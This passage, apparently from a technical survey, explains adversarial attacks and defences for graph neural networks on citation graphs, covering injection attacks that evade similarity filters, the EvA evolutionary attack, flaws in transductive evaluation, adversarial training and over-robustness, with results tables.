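Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a defence than failing it. If GCN-SVD were new and had been tried only on the poisoned graphs made for the other models, it would score between 0.14 and 0.29, slightly better than a GCN on most of them. Those scores would give no sign that an attack made for GCN-SVD could bring its score down to 0.02.

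Some later papers on defences include an adaptive attack from the start, as Wang and colleagues did for their artificial nodes.

### Fake nodes that resemble their neighbours

The attacks so far change links between existing papers. In a graph injection attack, the attacker instead adds new nodes, chooses their features, and links them to existing ones. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proves that, against an undefended GCN with fixed weights and no ReLU, injection can do at least as much harm as changing edges, with a budget no larger. The proof replaces each added link with a fake node connected to the same two papers. The attacker can choose the fake node's features to have the same effect on the target as the link, then adjust them to do more harm.

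This freedom makes the fake nodes easy to spot. The same paper shows that each step of the adjustment either makes the fake node less similar to its target or leaves the similarity unchanged. A filter such as GNNGuard can then remove nearly all the false links. On Cora, the best similarity filter classified 83.1 per cent of papers correctly under an ordinary injection attack, down from 85.7 per cent without an attack.

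The remedy for the attacker is to ask for similarity as well as harm. Since an attacker doesn't know most of the labels, the paper measures homophily by features. For a node $u$ with neighbours $N(u)$, it is

$$h_u=\cos(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}$$

which is high when the node resembles the mixture of its neighbours. The attacker then maximises the model's loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $h_u$ over the fake nodes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the fake nodes blend in better, at the cost of some harm to models without a filter.

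A fake neighbour can be similar enough to the target to pass a filter and still change the target's predicted class. Suppose each paper has two features, and a model classifies it as neural networks if the first is larger and as learning theory if the second is. The target has the features (1, 0.8), so the model narrowly classifies it as neural networks. Adding a fake neighbour with the features (−1, 1) would make the average of the two (0, 0.9), which the model classifies as learning theory. But this neighbour's cosine similarity to the target is −0.11, so a filter would remove it. A fake neighbour with the features (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.62 and passes. The average is then (0.5, 0.9), which the model still classifies as learning theory.

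The table shows the best similarity filter's accuracy (%) under the simplest of these injection attacks, with and without the homophily term. Computers is a network of products that people buy together.

| Dataset | No attack | Ordinary injection | With homophily term | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
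| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 52.5 |

On Cora, accuracy with a filter that had seemed to stop the attack almost completely fell by another 30 percentage points. A stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy to 42.2 per cent. The effect was much smaller on Citeseer, where the filter remained more accurate than the network that did not use links.

Some models held up better under the attack in the table. The best of those combining other defences, such as normalising each layer and training on attacked data, still classified 78.0 per cent of papers on Cora correctly. But the attacker used a plain GCN as the surrogate and did not know about these defences, so this figure is again only an upper bound on the model's robustness.

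Other attacks get past similarity filters without a homophily term. *GANI* reports that its fake nodes lowered the accuracy of GCN-Jaccard on Cora from 83.6 to 78.4 per cent, while five earlier attacks left it at 81.5 or more. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the task is to classify whole graphs of social-network users, and the attacker inserts real users from other graphs without changing their features. Homophily hardly changed, and no attacked graph fell below the lowest value in the training graphs, so a check for unusually low homophily would have found nothing.

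### A search without gradients

Much of the work in attacking the seven defences went into repairing gradients. *EvA* (2025) avoids the problem with an evolutionary search, which only needs the model's predictions. The same program can attack a plain GCN or a defence with hard cutoffs. It works as follows:

1. Create 1,024 random candidates, each a list of node pairs whose links the attack would add or delete. The length of the list is the budget.
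2. Apply each candidate to the graph and measure the model's accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the candidate.
3. Pick two candidates at random and keep the better one as a parent. Repeat this to find a second parent.
4. Build a new candidate from sections of the two parents' lists.
5. Replace a few entries at random. The new pairs must include a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly.
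6. Repeat from step 2 with the new candidates, 500 times in all.

Because the search scores whole lists, it can find changes that do harm only in combination. The previous best attack, PRBCD, is a version of the projected-gradient attack that saves memory by working on part of the adjacency matrix at a time. The table compares the percentage accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML under the two attacks. Without an attack, its accuracy is 81.1%.

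| Edges changed | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

The paper reports an average advantage of about 11 per cent over the best earlier attack, measured in percentage points of accuracy. The average in this table is 10.5 points. The GCN is the same in both columns, so the earlier estimate of its robustness at a 5 per cent budget was at least 13 points too high.

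Most of the improvement comes from the choice of objective. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, a basic evolutionary search that used the ordinary training loss left the GCN at 78.9 per cent accuracy, a weaker result than that of any serious gradient attack. Choosing the random replacements more carefully lowered this to 72.5. Using accuracy instead of the loss alone lowered it to 54.0, and both changes together lowered it to 53.0. An attacker can raise the ordinary loss by making wrong predictions even more wrong, but can lower accuracy only by causing new errors. Gradient attacks cannot use accuracy directly, because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

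Soft-Median-GDC again did better than the other models. Many models became less accurate than a network that ignores edges when EvA changed about 5 per cent of the edges, but Soft-Median-GDC did so only at 20 per cent or more. It has now kept an advantage under two different kinds of adaptive attack, which is better evidence of robustness than most defences have.

EvA's lead over PRBCD was smaller in the transductive setting of the original GCN task than in the inductive setting shown in the table. When the attacks changed 15 per cent of the edges, a GCN kept 58.7 per cent accuracy under EvA and 60.5 per cent under PRBCD, a gap of two points instead of 15. In targeted attacks, PRBCD did better when limited to one change, and EvA did better when allowed two or more. With up to ten changes per target on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

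One EvA attack with the standard settings also needs about half a million predictions, far more than an outside attacker could usually request. A researcher testing their own model has no such limit, and more computing time keeps improving EvA's results, whereas PRBCD soon stops benefiting. EvA covers only evasion; for poisoning, the same search would have to train a new model for each of the half a million candidates.

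## When the test nodes are known during training

In the transductive setting, the defender has already trained on every test paper, with its genuine words and links, before an evasion attack takes place. Gosch and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper on adversarial training that a defender can therefore get a perfect robustness score by keeping a copy of the training graph and using it in place of any graph that arrives later.

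### A model that remembers the clean graph

Take any trained model $f$ and the clean graph $G$ it trained on. The attacker picks an altered graph $G'$ from $\mathcal{B}(G)$, the set of all graphs within the budget. Now give the model a memory, which replaces the altered graph with the stored one before every prediction:

$$f_{\text{mem}}(G')=f(G)$$

In the five-paper example, adding links from T to Q and R lowered T's margin from 0.64 to −0.11. A model that stored the graph during training would still have T linked only to S in its stored copy, and using that copy would give a margin of 0.64 again.

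Let $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)$ be the number of test papers that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the number it misclassifies on the worst graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$. Proposition 1 is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_{\text{mem}})=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{mem}})$$

The first equality holds because the memory makes no difference on the clean graph, and the second holds because the attacker's graph never reaches the model. If a GCN classifies 815 of 1,000 test papers correctly, it still classifies 815 correctly after an attack that rewires the whole graph.

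Proposition 2 states that nobody can do better. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights with the fewest errors on the clean graph. Adding a memory to this model then solves the much harder problem of minimising errors under the worst attack. The proof starts from the fact that an attacker may always leave the graph alone, so $G$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{B}(G)$. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the clean one, $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$, whatever the weights. Combining this with Proposition 1 gives

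$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\theta^*,\text{mem}})=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\le\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

Finding $\theta^*$ would require the labels of the test papers, so Proposition 2 describes an ideal. Proposition 1 doesn't require those labels and applies to any trained model.

Nobody would publish a defence that openly stores the clean graph. An owner who has a clean copy of a network and expects no genuine changes can keep using the copy. This doesn't work for a growing citation network, because new papers arrive along with the attacker's edits and the old copy has no entry for them. A transductive evasion test doesn't separate these two situations, so a defence that stores the clean graph in some less obvious form will also score well.

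### Adversarial training and pseudo-labels

Gosch and colleagues were mainly interested in adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked data so that it learns to withstand attacks. It is one of the few defences for image classifiers that have lasted. For a graph with $m$ labelled nodes, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\big)$$

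where $\ell$ is the loss on one node. The inner part is an attacker who looks for the graph with the highest loss, and the outer part is training, which looks for weights that keep even this loss low. An exact solution is out of reach, so the two take turns. The defender attacks the current model, takes one training step on the resulting graph, throws that graph away, and attacks again. Gosch and colleagues start with ten steps on the clean graph and then run a short attack of 20 steps before each training step.

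Xu and colleagues had applied the method to GCNs in 2019, in the same paper as their projected-gradient attack. They combined it with self-training, which works in two rounds. A first model, with weights $\theta'$, trains in the ordinary way and predicts a class for every unlabelled node. A second model then starts from new random weights and trains on all $n$ nodes, with these predictions as pseudo-labels:

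$$\min_\theta\;\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\;\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big)\Big\}$$

In the second sum, the model receives the attacked graph $G'$, but its pseudo-labels come from the clean graph $G$. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so this trains the model to give each test node under attack the same answer that a GNN gave it before any attack. On Cora, about four in five of those answers are correct. The effect is similar to that of the memory in Proposition 1, except that the weights store answers instead of a graph.

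Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora with each method, with both, and with neither, then attacking each version. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could reduce that accuracy, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. They found the same pattern for other GNNs, on Citeseer, and when they cut the training budget from 10 to 5 per cent of the edges.

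So the gains that Xu and colleagues credited to adversarial training came mostly from the pseudo-labels. This does not prove that information about the clean test papers was responsible, because self-training also helps by giving the model many more training examples. A more flexible model provided clearer evidence.

### Near-perfect robustness on Cora

A GCN has no way to trust neighbours less, because its mixing weights depend only on the degrees. GPRGNN, which did poorly in the tests of models for heterophilous graphs, can adjust them. It first applies an ordinary neural network to each paper's words, which gives a matrix of scores $H$, and then computes

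$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^kH\Big)$$

The coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the weight of the scores after $k$ mixing steps, and training sets all eleven coefficients. This adjustable mixing is called learned diffusion. If $\gamma_0=1$ and the others are zero, only $H$ remains, and the model does not use the edges, so changing them cannot affect it.

Gosch and colleagues combined self-training for GPRGNN with adversarial training in which the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contains. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on the transductive Cora task. The greedy attack follows the gradient and changes one edge at a time.

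| Edges changed | Projected gradient | PRBCD | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 5% | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| 25% | 81.8 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| 50% | 81.7 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| 100% | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 |

Accuracy never fell by more than a point on Cora-ML and Citeseer either. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy quickly.

After an attacker has made as many changes as there were links, the citation network should contain little useful information, so a model that still classifies more than 80 per cent of papers correctly can hardly be using it. Yet a neural network trained only on the words of the labelled papers does far worse on Cora. The extra accuracy must have come from the pseudo-labels. The model that produced them used the clean links to classify the test papers, and GPRGNN then learned to match each paper's words to its pseudo-label. It would have no memorised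 label for a paper that was not in the training graph.

Gosch and colleagues counted eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs and found that all eight tested it against evasion in the transductive setting. Most of these studies used less flexible models, which probably benefited much less than GPRGNN did here. But a transductive result doesn't show how much of a gain would remain on papers not seen during training.

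### Why poisoning is different

The trick requires a clean graph to store, but under poisoning the defender has only the graph the attacker has edited. A model that memorises this graph also memorises the edits, and pseudo-labels computed on it contain the errors those edits cause. In the weight-swapping experiment on Metattack, training on a clean graph prevented nearly all the damage.

Zügner and colleagues had already preferred poisoning for transductive tests in 2018, and called attacks on a model with fixed weights "not realistic" in that setting. Gosch and colleagues added that the results of such attacks can be meaningless even if the threat is realistic.

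The 2026 certificates of Gosch and colleagues cover poisoning, so they can use both the transductive setting and pseudo-labels without this flaw. The flaw depends on whether the pseudo-labels come from data that the attacker could have changed.

### Withholding the test papers

For evasion attacks, Gosch and colleagues recommend the inductive setting. They remove the validation and test papers from the training graph, along with their words, links and labels. On most graphs they draw 20 labelled papers per class for training and 20 for validation, then set aside a further 10 per cent of all nodes for testing, sampled in proportion to class size. The rest stay in the training graph without labels. For Cora-ML, this means 140 training labels, 140 validation papers, 281 test papers and about 2,250 unlabelled papers. They add the test papers and their links to the graph only when the attack begins.

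The quantity to minimise also changes. Let $G^+$ be the graph after a set $\mathcal{I}$ of new nodes has joined. The defender doesn't know in advance which nodes will arrive, so the loss is an average over the possibilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{G^+}\Big[\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G^+)}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(G')_i,\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A stored copy of $G$ doesn't contain the nodes in $\mathcal{I}$, so the proofs of both propositions fail. The same formula covers a graph whose existing nodes change over time and a test graph unrelated to the training graph.

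Memorizing the training graph still helps in a limited way, because a model could undo edits between two papers it saw in training. *EvA* therefore considers only changes that involve a node under attack. Self-training is also legitimate now, since the pseudo-labels belong to papers that are not in the test set.

The next table shows each model's accuracy on Cora-ML in this setting after a PRBCD attack aimed at that model. The budget is 25 per cent of the test papers' links, or about 200 changes for 281 papers. ChebNetII also learns its mixing, but uses a different kind of polynomial.

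| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.0 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| APPNP | 42.3 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| ChebNetII | 44.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| GPRGNN | 46.6 | 54.9 | 69.0 |

Self-training raised the GCN's accuracy by six points even though no information about the test papers could leak into training, so some of its benefit in the transductive experiment probably did not come from leakage. Adversarial training added almost nothing for the GCN and APPNP, whose mixing is fixed, but 14 points for GPRGNN. On the clean graph, the adversarially trained GPRGNN and an ordinary GCN both scored 82.5 per cent. Soft-Median-GDC, the most robust of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, reached 55.4 per cent under the same attack with ordinary training, better than the adversarially trained ChebNetII but well below GPRGNN.

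Results on the other citation networks were similar. Under the same relative budget, adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 66.3 per cent on Cora, 64.3 on Citeseer and 68.8 on Pubmed, while an ordinary GCN scored 44.1, 38.0 and 39.3. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, GPRGNN scored 28.9 per cent and the GCN 6.9, but without an attack GPRGNN was 3.5 points less accurate than the GCN.

These are large gains, but the robustness is no longer near-perfect. On Cora, a 25 per cent PRBCD attack lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by 0.4 points in the transductive test and 13.6 points in the inductive one. The two tests use different training attacks and count the budget differently, so not all of this difference is due to the withheld papers. The inductive accuracies may also be too high, since *EvA* later found changes that harmed an undefended GCN much more than PRBCD's did.

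### What the trained model does with the links

Most of the evidence suggests that GPRGNN is robust because it has learned to use the links very little, rather than to use them carefully. After adversarial training with PRBCD, its coefficients $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large, and those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Mixing twice sends part of a paper's own scores to its neighbours and back, so Gosch and colleagues interpret both large coefficients as mainly carrying information about the paper itself.

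The certificates on Citeseer fit this reading. Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which here takes a model's majority vote over random copies of the graph. Each copy loses 60 per cent of the links and gains 1 per cent of the missing ones. Because so many links are missing, each paper gets roughly 20 false links and keeps only one or two genuine ones. The vote was right for 38 per cent of the papers with an ordinary GCN and 71 per cent with an adversarially trained GPRGNN. Nearly all of the GPRGNN's correct predictions were provably safe against three added links. To do this with so many false links, a model must rely mainly on the papers' words.

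In the inductive setting, it is fair for the model to rely on words, because the test papers' words are new to it. It can learn a good deal about which words go with which topic from pseudo-labels for thousands of other papers. But if a model barely uses the links, much of the reason for using a GNN is lost. Gosch and colleagues found that the model used more of the graph when it was trained against an attack with a limit on changes per node.

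The method helped much less on ogbn-arxiv, where the split follows publication dates and every training paper has a label, so self-training does not apply. When PRBCD changed 5 per cent of the edges, GPRGNN scored 54.0 per cent with ordinary training and at best 53.4 per cent with adversarial training. Under the attack that limits changes per node, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6 to 55.9 per cent. Training against a stronger attack doubled the number of changes needed to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores links.

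### Which setting researchers use now

Some later papers keep the test nodes out of training. *AuditVotes* (2025), which proposes a certified defence, excludes validation and test nodes from the training graph and cites the flaw in the transductive setting as its reason. *EvA* does the same for attacks. Its training graph is part of a larger validation graph, which is part of the full test graph. It reports transductive results only for completeness.

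The large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues (2026) is still transductive for both poisoning and evasion. It tests each attacked graph first with the weights from clean training (evasion) and then after retraining (poisoning). Ngo and colleagues justify their 10/10/80 split by common practice. The transductive setting is sound for poisoning but open to the objection in principle for evasion, although a plain GCN has no pseudo-labels or stored graph to exploit.

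The table uses their figures to compare the two threats directly. It gives the percentage of targets that each attack made a GCN misclassify by changing a single edge.

| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion | Citeseer, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| PRBCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.3 |

Retraining made Nettack's edits more harmful here, although Zügner and colleagues had worried that it might repair the damage. Of the seven attacks, PRBCD caused the most errors under evasion on both graphs, and Nettack caused the most under poisoning. The differences on Cora are about as large as the variation between runs, so the change in ranking there may be due to chance. The change is clearer on Citeseer.

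Conformal prediction gives a different reason for staying with the transductive setting. A conformal method returns a set of possible classes rather than a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. It holds back some labelled papers for calibration and records the score that the model gives to each paper's true class. With 100 calibration papers, it sets the threshold so that at least 91 of these scores pass. For a new paper, it returns every class whose score passes. Robust versions lower the threshold further so that the guarantee still holds under any change within a budget, which makes the sets larger.

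Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, tested a robust conformal prediction method on Cora-ML against an attacker who can add up to one word to a paper and delete up to three. The setting was transductive, and they acknowledge that a model could be perfectly robust there by memorising the clean data. They argue that the experiment still shows which of two methods gives smaller prediction sets, since the conditions are the same for both. That is a reasonable way to compare certificates, but the results don't show how well either method would protect a real network.

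Both researchers also worked on *EvA*, so they know how to run an inductive test, but their method makes one difficult. The guarantee requires calibration papers and new papers to be interchangeable. However, new papers alter the scores of the calibration papers they link to. Recomputing the calibration scores on the larger graph is enough when there is no attacker. If an attacker has changed a new paper's words, a GCN mixes the false words into linked calibration papers, which contaminates their recomputed scores and shifts the threshold. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski leave this problem to future work.

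## How many edges can change before the right answer changes

Researchers usually consider an attack successful when it changes a model's prediction, but the new prediction is an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. A person can check this for an altered photograph of a cat but not for an altered citation network, so researchers count the changed edges and assume that a small number of changes leaves every paper's class the same.

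The five-paper example shows how this can go wrong. Nettack made the surrogate misclassify T, a paper on learning theory, by linking it to Q and R. But two of T's three links now lead to papers on neural networks, so a person who knew only the topics of T's neighbours would give the same answer as the surrogate.

### Small budgets and papers with few links

In their paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues use Cora-ML to illustrate the problem. They write that 5 per cent of the dataset's edges corresponds to 798 changes, although the average paper in it has only 5.68 links.

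The figure of 798 is twice what it should be. It is 5 per cent of 15,962, the number of edges listed for Cora-ML in the dataset table of a companion paper, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023). That number counts every link twice, once in each direction, whereas the same table counts each of Cora's 5,278 links once. Cora-ML has 7,981 undirected edges, so 5 per cent allows 399 changes. The average of 5.68 is correct, because each link belongs to two papers. The error doesn't affect the experiments on adversarial training, where the budget is a share of the test papers' links.

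The argument also holds after the correction, because 399 is still 70 times the average number of links. If the attacker spread 399 changes evenly, they would affect fewer than a third of the 2,810 papers, once each. But a global budget lets the attacker concentrate them. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so the attacker could give 133 of these papers three false links each, which would outnumber their genuine ones. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN using PRBCD with budgets of 10 and 25 per cent, most of the successfully attacked papers had more changed links than original links.

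### Graphs with a known right answer

To measure how often such changes alter the right answer, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from rules they chose. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, and each node is equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A node's 21 features vary at random around the centre of its class. Two nodes are linked with probability $p=0.63$ per cent if they share a class and $q=0.15$ per cent if they don't. On average, a node has 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, almost exactly as in Cora. The remaining setting, $K$, is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations. At $K=0.1$ the features are almost no help in determining a node's class, and at $K=5$ they are nearly sufficient.

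Anyone who knows these rules can calculate which class is more probable for a node, given its features, its links and the classes of all other nodes. A classifier that always picks the more probable class is called a Bayes classifier, and no other classifier is right more often. Gosch and colleagues take its prediction as the node's true class.

Its decision comes down to a sum. If a node has $s$ links to class $c$ and $t$ links to the other class $c'$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of $c$ is roughly

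$$\ln\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}+(s-t)\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

where $x$ stands for the node's features. The missing links also count, but they nearly cancel out when the classes are equally large. For a typical node of class $c$ the first term is $K^2/2$, and $\ln(p/q)$ is about 1.44. Adding a link to the other class therefore lowers the sum by 1.44, and so does deleting a link to the node's own class. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other changes to a node's links alter the decision faster, and it makes no difference which node of the other class the attacker picks.

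For a typical node at $K=1$ with three links to its own class and one to the other, the sum is 0.5 + 2 × 1.44 = 3.38. Two harmful changes lower it to 0.50, and a third lowers it to −0.94, so three changes are enough to make the other class more probable.

For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They then linked every test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed. The first two result columns give the Bayes classifier's accuracy in per cent, and the others the percentage of test nodes whose most probable class changed.

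| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and links | 1 change | 3 changes | As many changes as links | Two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

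The last column uses Nettack's 2018 budget, which at $K=1.0$ was enough to change the right answer for 99.4 per cent of the nodes. The vote count for a paper whose neighbours all share its topic shows why. Such a node keeps its class only if its features outweigh two links, and at $K=1.0$ few nodes have features that indicate their class that strongly.

A model that keeps its predictions under every attack within this budget would therefore be wrong about nearly every attacked node, judged by the Bayes classifier. With a budget of one edge, the right answer changed for only 9.1 per cent of the nodes.

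### Robustness beyond the right answer

These results led Gosch and colleagues to separate two kinds of altered graph. Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the judge, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ an altered graph within the budget. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree about a node on the clean graph. The altered graph is *adversarial* for that node if

$$g(G')=g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')\neq g(G)$$

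so the right answer stays the same but the model's answer changes. It is an *over-robust* example if

$$g(G')\neq g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')=g(G)$$

so the right answer changes but the model's answer stays the same.

The usual tests detect only adversarial examples, not over-robust ones. A model that puts every node in the same class has no adversarial examples, because its prediction never changes. But it has an over-robust example at every node that it classified correctly at first and whose true class can change within the edge budget.

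Gosch and colleagues count how many changes a model withstands, relative to the node's number of links, and measure over-robustness as the share of these changes beyond the point where the right answer changes. In the example with four links, a model that withstands four changes should have withstood only two, so half of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

The table gives this share as a percentage at $K=0.5$, when the number of changes allowed equals the node's number of links. The mild attack links a node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own.

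| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Over-robustness, mild attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Network without links | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 |

Under the mild attack, nearly a third of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness, not far below the share for a network that ignores links. A GCN mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, not their labels, so new neighbours with similar features hardly change the mixture, even when their known labels are all of the other class.

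Label propagation does use those labels. In the combined model, nodes with known labels keep them, the GCN's predictions fill in the rest, and both then spread along the links. This reduced over-robustness and raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. But the conditions were ideal for it, because every node except the test node had a known label. On Cora's standard split, only about one paper in 20 has a known label.

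Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. Under DICE, which links nodes to random nodes of the other class, label propagation looked the least robust by a wide margin. When Gosch and colleagues counted only changes that preserved the true class, label propagation was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. Under stronger attacks, such as Nettack and a greedy version of PRBCD that attacks each model directly, the two ways of counting gave nearly the same ranking. A strong attack usually changes the prediction before the right answer changes, so over-robustness has little effect on the comparison. This is another reason to test defences with adaptive attacks.

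In principle, a model can avoid both failures without losing accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove this for classifying one newly added node, using the Bayes classifier to define the right answer. Their proof assumes a type of model that can represent the Bayes classifier, and they leave open whether common GNNs can.

### From synthetic graphs to Cora

Nobody knows the rules that produced Cora, so its Bayes classifier can't be computed. The synthetic graphs match Cora's average numbers of links within and between classes, and papers with few links are even more common in Cora. But Cora has seven topics instead of two, and its features are words. It is also unclear which $K$ matches Cora. A network that uses only the words classifies about 65 per cent of Cora's papers correctly, which is close to the 68.4 per cent at $K=1.0$, but this score is much harder to reach with seven classes than with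 two.

On real graphs, Gosch and colleagues could therefore only count how many false links they could add before a prediction changed. They linked a correctly classified paper to more and more papers on one other topic, starting with those most similar to it, and stopped when the prediction changed or after 128 links. On Cora-ML, with most labels available for training, half of the papers with a single genuine link kept their predicted topic after more than ten false ones. Label propagation's predictions changed after fewer than half as many links as the GCN's, although its accuracy, 84.0 per cent, was only three points lower.

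With 20 training labels per topic, the effect was larger. For papers with one link on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, the GCN withstood more than 40 false links on average. This average uses, for each paper, the wrong topic that took the most false links to change the prediction. On Pubmed, most predictions seemed to withstand all 128 false links. Adding label propagation to the GCN lowered these numbers and left accuracy about the same. Label propagation alone was close to guessing, with 13.0 per cent accuracy on Cora. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the low label rate, but that can't be the whole reason, since Kipf and Welling list 68.0 per cent for label propagation with equally few labels.

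The experiment makes the GCN more likely to keep its original prediction, because it adds the neighbours least likely to change it. Still, the same kind of model that often fails after a single well-chosen edge can keep its prediction after dozens of others. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust quarter of the predictions are over-robust, but they can't confirm it without a way to determine the right answer after the edges change.

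Whether this is a fault depends on what determines the true class. The topic of a published paper depends on its text, and a false entry in a citation database doesn't change it. A person who reads the paper has much better evidence than a list of words, more like $K=5$ than $K=1$, and would rightly ignore the false links. The Bayes classifier assumes that all links are genuine. Over-robustness is a more serious problem when new links reflect a real change in the node. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account and tries to stay undetected. A model that keeps classifying the account as honest, whatever its new links, is wrong.

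In tests by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack and PRBCD made a GCN misclassify about 30 per cent of targets on Cora by changing one edge. If Cora resembles the synthetic graphs, a one-edge change alters the right answer for at most about a tenth of nodes, so most of these errors are real. Nettack's near-total success with its original budget is harder to interpret.

### Rules that look at the whole graph

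Nettack's safeguard is to preserve the degree distribution, but an attacker can do this exactly and still change what the links reveal about every node. In the five-paper graph, replacing the links P–Q and S–T with P–T and S–Q leaves every paper with the same number of links, but the share of links within a topic falls from three in four to one in four. T is now linked only to a paper on neural networks, and Q only to one on learning theory. Gosch and colleagues also tested the rule on synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law, and Nettack produced almost the same over-robustness with its degree test as without it.

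Homophily is more closely related to the true class, but the version that compares a node's features with those of its neighbours was designed for attacks that insert fake nodes. Changes to existing edges barely alter its distribution, so a limit on it rules out few of them. An attacker can also link a node to members of the other class whose features resemble those of the node's own class. This changes the node's most probable class but leaves the measured homophily about the same.

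*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) introduces BadGraph, a newer attack that changes both the links and the texts of nodes. The paper argues that overall homophily can change only slightly if the budgets for both kinds of change are small, and it presents this bound as a formal guarantee of stealth. The bound does not guarantee that a node's true class stays the same. Three false links can outnumber the two genuine links of a paper in Cora-ML, yet they lower the graph's overall share of same-class links by only about 0.0003. Unlike a change to an image that nobody can see, a hard-to-detect change to a graph can alter the right answer for the node it affects.

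### A limit for each node

A more direct remedy is to limit the edge changes at each node as well as the total. Attacks on a single target have long had such a limit, but according to Gosch and colleagues, their LR-BCD was the first attack on many nodes at once to have one.

LR-BCD is a version of PRBCD that fits the fractional changes to the budget differently after each gradient step. It sorts them from largest to smallest and accepts each one only if the total budget and the budgets of both nodes still have room for it. This is much faster than an exact calculation and seems to weaken the attack very little, since LR-BCD without limits per node did about as much damage as PRBCD on Cora-ML.

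On most graphs, the limit on changes to a node's links is half its number of links, rounded down. A paper with one link can therefore have no changes, and a paper with two or three links can have one. In the five-paper graph, P and S may each have one change and the others none. The only permitted change is to delete the link between P and S, which is the only link between papers on different topics.

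The table shows how these limits change the measured accuracy of an ordinary GCN, in per cent. The setting is inductive, and the budgets are again shares of the test papers' links.

| Graph | No attack | 10%, total only | 10%, with node limits | 25%, total only | 25%, with node limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
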